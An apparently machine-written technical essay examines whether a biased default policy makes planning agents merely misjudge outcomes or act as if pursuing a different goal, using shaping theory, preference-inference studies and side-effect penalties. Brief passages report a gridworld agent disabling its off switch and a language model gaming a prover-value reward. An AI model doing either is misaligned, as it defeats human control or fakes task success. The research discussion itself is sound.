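The Rainbow agent drank the whisky under one learning rule and avoided it under another, although the rewards were the same. Someone who saw only its behaviour might conclude that the first version had a preference for whisky.

A biased default policy can make an agent misjudge how to reach its goal while the goal stays the same. This is the weakest of three claims, and experiments in games and control tasks support it. A stronger claim is that the bias makes the agent act as if it had a different goal. The strongest is that training turns the misjudgement into a preference that remains even when the planner improves.

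### A project with ten steps

Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0.6 or start a project that pays 1 if ten later steps all succeed and 0 otherwise. Rollouts estimate the project's value as (1 − e)^10, where e is the default policy's error rate per step, so the agent turns the project down when e is above about 5%. If the default policy's error rate is 10% but the agent's actual rate is 1%, the agent rejects a project worth 0.90. If the rates are reversed, the agent expects 0.90, starts the project and gets 0.35 on average, which is less than the safe option.

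In both cases the agent wants the same reward and only its forecast is wrong. But its choices match those of an agent with accurate forecasts and a different goal. In the pessimistic case, the estimate for a project with n steps is the true value multiplied by

(0.90/0.99)^n ≈ 0.91^n

The agent therefore behaves like an accurate forecaster with a discount factor of 0.91 per step. It values a payoff of 1 that is ten steps away at 0.39, so its pessimism about its own later work looks like impatience. The optimistic agent overvalues the payoff by 10% per step, or by a factor of 2.6 over ten steps, so it seems to prefer long projects.

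This calculation uses an invented example, so it shows that the two explanations can predict the same choices, but not how often they do so in real agents.

### One-step planning as a different reward

The resemblance to another goal is more general than the project example. A planner that looks one step ahead takes the action with the highest average of r + γV^π(s′), where s′ is the next state. Define a new reward by subtracting the value of the present state:

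r̃ = r + γV^π(s′) − V^π(s)

The average of r̃ for an action is Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), the action's advantage under the default policy. V^π(s) is the same for every action, so subtracting it doesn't change which action scores highest. The planner therefore acts exactly like an agent that maximises the next r̃ and ignores all later rewards.

Adding such a term to a reward is called potential-based shaping, and the function that supplies the differences, here V^π, is the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever the potential. The reason is that the added terms cancel over time. After H steps, the total is

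r̃₁ + γr̃₂ + … + γ^(H−1)r̃_H = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1)r_H + γ^H·V^π(s_H) − V^π(s₀)

If the planner simulates to the end of the task, the value of the final state is zero and the two totals differ only by the constant V^π(s₀), so both rewards rank all plans in the same order. In a task that never ends, the difference approaches this constant as H grows, because γ^H shrinks to zero. If the planner stops earlier, the term γ^H·V^π(s_H) remains and can change the ranking.

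In the pessimistic agent's project, let γ = 1 and let c be the default policy's value at the start. The safe option has a shaped reward of 0.6 − c, and starting the project has one of 0.35 − c. Each successful step then adds a further shaped reward, from 0.04 for the first to 0.10 for the last, for a total of 0.65. A planner that includes all ten steps and can avoid mistakes therefore compares 1 − c with 0.6 − c and starts the project. A one-step planner leaves out the later rewards, so it compares 0.35 − c with 0.6 − c and takes the safe option.

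Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, proved the same equivalence for any value function at the leaves of a fixed-depth search. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, used this equivalence to connect imitation of an expert with reinforcement learning. If the expert's values are optimal, looking one step ahead is enough to choose optimal actions. They also constructed a problem in which a one-step planner's loss is proportional to the worst-case bound given earlier, because small errors in the values make the planner rank the actions incorrectly.

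The second claim is therefore correct in a limited sense. A short-sighted planner acts as if it had a different reward, but so does any one-step planner, including one that uses V* and always acts optimally. The different reward changes the planner's choices only if the default policy's values rank the actions wrongly within the planner's horizon. Unlike a real change of goal, this effect would disappear if the same agent could plan to the end.

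Other additions to a reward have no such guarantee. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an agent from 1998 that was learning to ride a bicycle. It received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. With a potential, the bonuses for approaching and the penalties for leaving would have cancelled out on every lap. The language model that learned to write "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" had a similar incentive, because its training reward used the prover's value itself instead of the change in that value.

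### What an observer would infer

Both agents value completing the project at 1. An observer who assumes that each agent correctly forecasts its own success would infer a value below 0.6/0.904 = 0.66 from the pessimistic agent's decision to reject the project, and a value of at least 0.6/0.349 = 1.72 from the optimistic agent's decision to accept it.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) studied this problem with agents that misjudge their own later choices. These agents discount a reward d steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how strongly delay reduces a reward's value. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

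For example, suppose that k = 1 and that eating a donut gives 10 points at once and −6 one step later, while a vegetarian meal gives 2 and then 6. The donut shop is on the way to the cafe, which is two steps further on.

| Distance from the donut shop | Value of the donut | Value of the vegetarian meal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| At the door | 7.00 | 2.17 |

From ten steps away, the agent sets out for the cafe, but when it reaches the door of the donut shop, it goes in. A naive agent, as Evans and colleagues call it, plans as though it will still rank its options the same way later, so it simulates a more patient policy than the one it will follow. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices correctly and may take a longer route to avoid the donut shop.

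An observer who ignores an agent's time inconsistency can get its preferences backwards. In one test, an agent ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once. A program built by Evans and colleagues, which infers preferences and biases together, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. A version that didn't model time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise.

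People reason in a similar way. In an experiment, 120 people saw either the naive agent's path or the sophisticated agent's, after two earlier episodes in which the agent had seemed to prefer the cafe. They gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

These results concern inference about simple simulated characters, and the program's candidate agents included some with the right kind of bias. An observer that considered only agents who forecast their own later steps correctly would still misread both project agents. A few choices may also be impossible to interpret, because the pessimistic agent and an accurate agent with a discount factor of 0.91 per step choose identically whenever the only options are safe payoffs and projects of this kind.

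### How training could preserve the bias

The strongest claim can be true only if the bias passes from the planner into the trained network. *When Search Teaches Style*, *A0C* and several other papers describe ways this could happen.

AlphaZero trains its network to match the share of visits that its search gave each move, so if biased estimates draw the search away from a move, the network learns to avoid that move too. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes the final result of the game as the value target for every state visited on the way. That result can correct a biased value, but an agent that always rejects the project never sees how it would have ended.

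*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that game results may also fail to reflect a position's true value, because they depend on randomly sampled moves and exploration noise. *A0C* (2018), a version of AlphaZero for continuous actions, instead takes its value targets from the search tree and adjusts them because small trees contain many exploratory choices. Such targets are less noisy than game results but can pass on any bias in the leaf estimates.

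A learned habit can then persist after the planner that caused it is replaced. Suppose that training has left the project with a policy prior of 0.01 and the safe option with 0.99, and that a new planner would evaluate the project correctly if it tried it. With the selection rule given earlier for MuZero, a constant of c = 1 and a starting value of 0 for untried options, the search takes about 3,800 simulations to try the project for the first time. With equal priors, it tries the project on the fourth simulation. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move, so a search with that budget would choose the safe option without ever trying the project. This calculation leaves out exploration noise, which makes the search more likely to try neglected options during training.

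In experiments, networks have learned to do unaided what they first did with the help of a planner or a prompt. Douglas and colleagues also tested their tic-tac-toe model without conditioning it on winning. After two rounds of training on games it had played while conditioned, its score when moving first rose from 0.57 to 0.77. Its score when moving second, which it never did in those training games, went from 0.33 to 0.32. The model had learned to play for a win without conditioning, but only in the situations it had practised. This is evidence that selected behaviour can persist, although the behaviour here was an improvement and not a bias.

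The choice of training target also affects later searches. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) trained a robot policy in two ways on the results of a tree search. The next search succeeded 32.3% of the time when the policy had learned only from steps in successful plans, and 52.8% when it had learned from every feasible step in the tree, including useful partial plans. Leaving some of one search's feasible steps out of training can therefore make the next search less successful, but this comparison doesn't show whether the policy became biased against certain outcomes or less skilled in general.

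*When Search Teaches Style* (2025) uses a design closer to the question. During self-play, it applies a tactical rule to the search, and this rule may restrict the moves available at the root. The rule's output never enters the network, and the form of the loss and the value target are the same in every version. The network can therefore learn the rule only through the search's visit counts and the resulting games. Replacing the tactical rule with a biased default policy would directly test whether the bias carries over to the network.

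Other results suggest that an inherited bias should fade. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that starting a learner with biased Q-values leads to the same updates as giving it a potential-based bonus. Ng and colleagues proved that such a bonus doesn't change the optimal policy, so a learner that keeps trying every action should eventually lose the initial bias. Douglas and colleagues' convergence proof similarly requires the starting policy to give every action some probability. Overestimates can persist when the planner rarely tries the actions whose values are wrong, as happens in TD-MPC2.

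Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers could use incoherence on purpose, by choosing training data that leave a powerful model mistaken about which complicated plans it can carry out. They did not test this, and their theorem suggests that further training on the model's own successes could undo the effect.

Designers can also change an agent's reward to compensate for a weak planner. In Sorg and colleagues' experiments, the agent had to cross small mazes with pits, and its designers wanted it to reach the exit as often as possible. A learning algorithm adjusted either the values at the leaves of the search or the whole reward function. With UCT, adjusted rewards led to nearly optimal behaviour at every search depth tested and did better than adjusted leaf values, because rewards can correct mistakes anywhere along a path. So designers may get the best results from a weak planner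 by giving it a reward that differs from their own. If someone later installs a stronger planner and keeps the adjusted reward, the agent could pursue whatever the adjustment rewards instead of the exit. This is an inference, since the experiments didn't replace the planner.

### When the default policy is part of the goal

In some designs, the default policy helps define the reward, so planning further cannot remove its influence. One example is a penalty for side effects, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a reward of

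r(s,a) − β·d(s′, b)

where s′ is the state after the action, b is a baseline state, d measures how much worse s′ is than b, and β sets the weight of the penalty. One version of d measures how many other states have become harder to reach.

If the baseline b is the state in which the agent started, the agent has a reason to stop any irreversible change, including changes it did not cause. In a gridworld with a conveyor belt, the agent took a plate of sushi off the belt before a customer could eat it. If b is instead the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing since the start, the agent may undo what it was rewarded for doing. It earned 50 points for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt, but with several versions of the penalty it then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken in the baseline.

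Krakovna and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing for that one step. An action can also have delayed effects, so they simulate what happens if the agent does nothing from then on. They call the result the rollout value:

RV(s) = (1 − γ)·[ V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + … ]

Here s₀ is s, the later states follow from inaction, and V measures, for example, how easily the agent could reach some other state. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the rollout that follows this action but not in the comparison rollout, so the agent receives a penalty immediately. With this method and a suitable measure of harm, the agent left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe. The results are averages over 20 runs of a simple learning agent in small gridworlds with an exact simulator.

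The default policy now determines what counts as harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. If the default policy is to do nothing, the rollout ends in a crash whether or not the agent has just spilled coffee in the car, so the spill adds no penalty. A default policy that follows the road would reveal the difference the spill makes. This is a thought experiment, but the problem follows from the formula, and a better planner would only find more harmful actions that incur no penalty.

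The choice of baseline can also affect human control. In another gridworld, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. When the baseline was inaction since the start, the agent disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses, but not if it also counted gains.

### Would better planning remove the distortion?

When the reward doesn't depend on the default policy, the best argument against calling the bias a change of goal is that enough planning removes it. The shaping theorem and UCT's convergence results both support this. In the robot rearrangement study, some actions got low estimates from their first rollout, but the estimates rose as the planner revisited those actions and found successful continuations. A real preference against those actions would not disappear when the planner found better ways to continue.

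Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, show the transition in a small example. Their method adds a guess h of each state's long-term value to the reward and shortens the horizon to match:

r̃ = r + (1 − λ)·γ·h(s′), with a discount factor of λγ

With λ = 0, the agent looks one step ahead and relies on h for the rest, while with λ = 1 it faces the original problem. In a chain of ten states where the best policy always goes right, an agent with h taken from a random policy found the best policy even with λ at or below 0.5. With h taken from a short-sighted policy, it failed at λ = 0.5 but succeeded as λ approached 1. Here again the stronger policy gave worse guidance, since the short-sighted policy earns more than the random one from the starting state.

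Better planning may still take too long to help, as when UCT needs more simulations than anyone could run. It can also make estimates less accurate. In Sorg and colleagues' mazes with random moves, a search that sampled only two outcomes per action and used optimal values at its leaves did better at depth 1 than at depth 3, because deeper trees accumulated more sampling errors. If an agent will slip in 10% of its later steps, a search that assumes it can avoid every slip will lead it to choose the project that yields 0.35.

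This suggests a test that keeps the reward fixed and varies the default policy and the amount of search. In the project example, suppose the planner can find the correct action for the first k steps and leaves the rest to the default policy. The table gives the planner's estimate of the project's value. The planner starts the project if this estimate is above 0.6. In the last column, the default policy is accurate, but the agent actually values completion at only 0.5.

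| Steps of lookahead (k) | 10% errors, completion worth 1 | 1% errors, completion worth 1 | 1% errors, completion worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The agent with the pessimistic default policy switches to the project when it looks six steps ahead, while the agent with the different goal never switches. If changing the default policy alters an agent's choice at low search budgets but not at high ones, the agent is misjudging the value of its options rather than pursuing a different goal.

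To test for a lasting preference, researchers would add a stage in which they train two copies of an agent on the same reward with different default policies, then give both the same planner. If the copies still choose differently, training has preserved some effect of the default policies. Researchers would then give both searches equal priors to see whether the difference comes from the policy network, and train the copies further with forced attempts at the neglected option to see how long the difference lasts.

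Researchers could test this in language-model agents by replacing only the model that chooses the later steps in each simulation. A program should score the results, because a model may have its own bias. The tasks should include short and long projects with the same payoff, since a wrong assumption about later errors has a larger effect when more steps remain.
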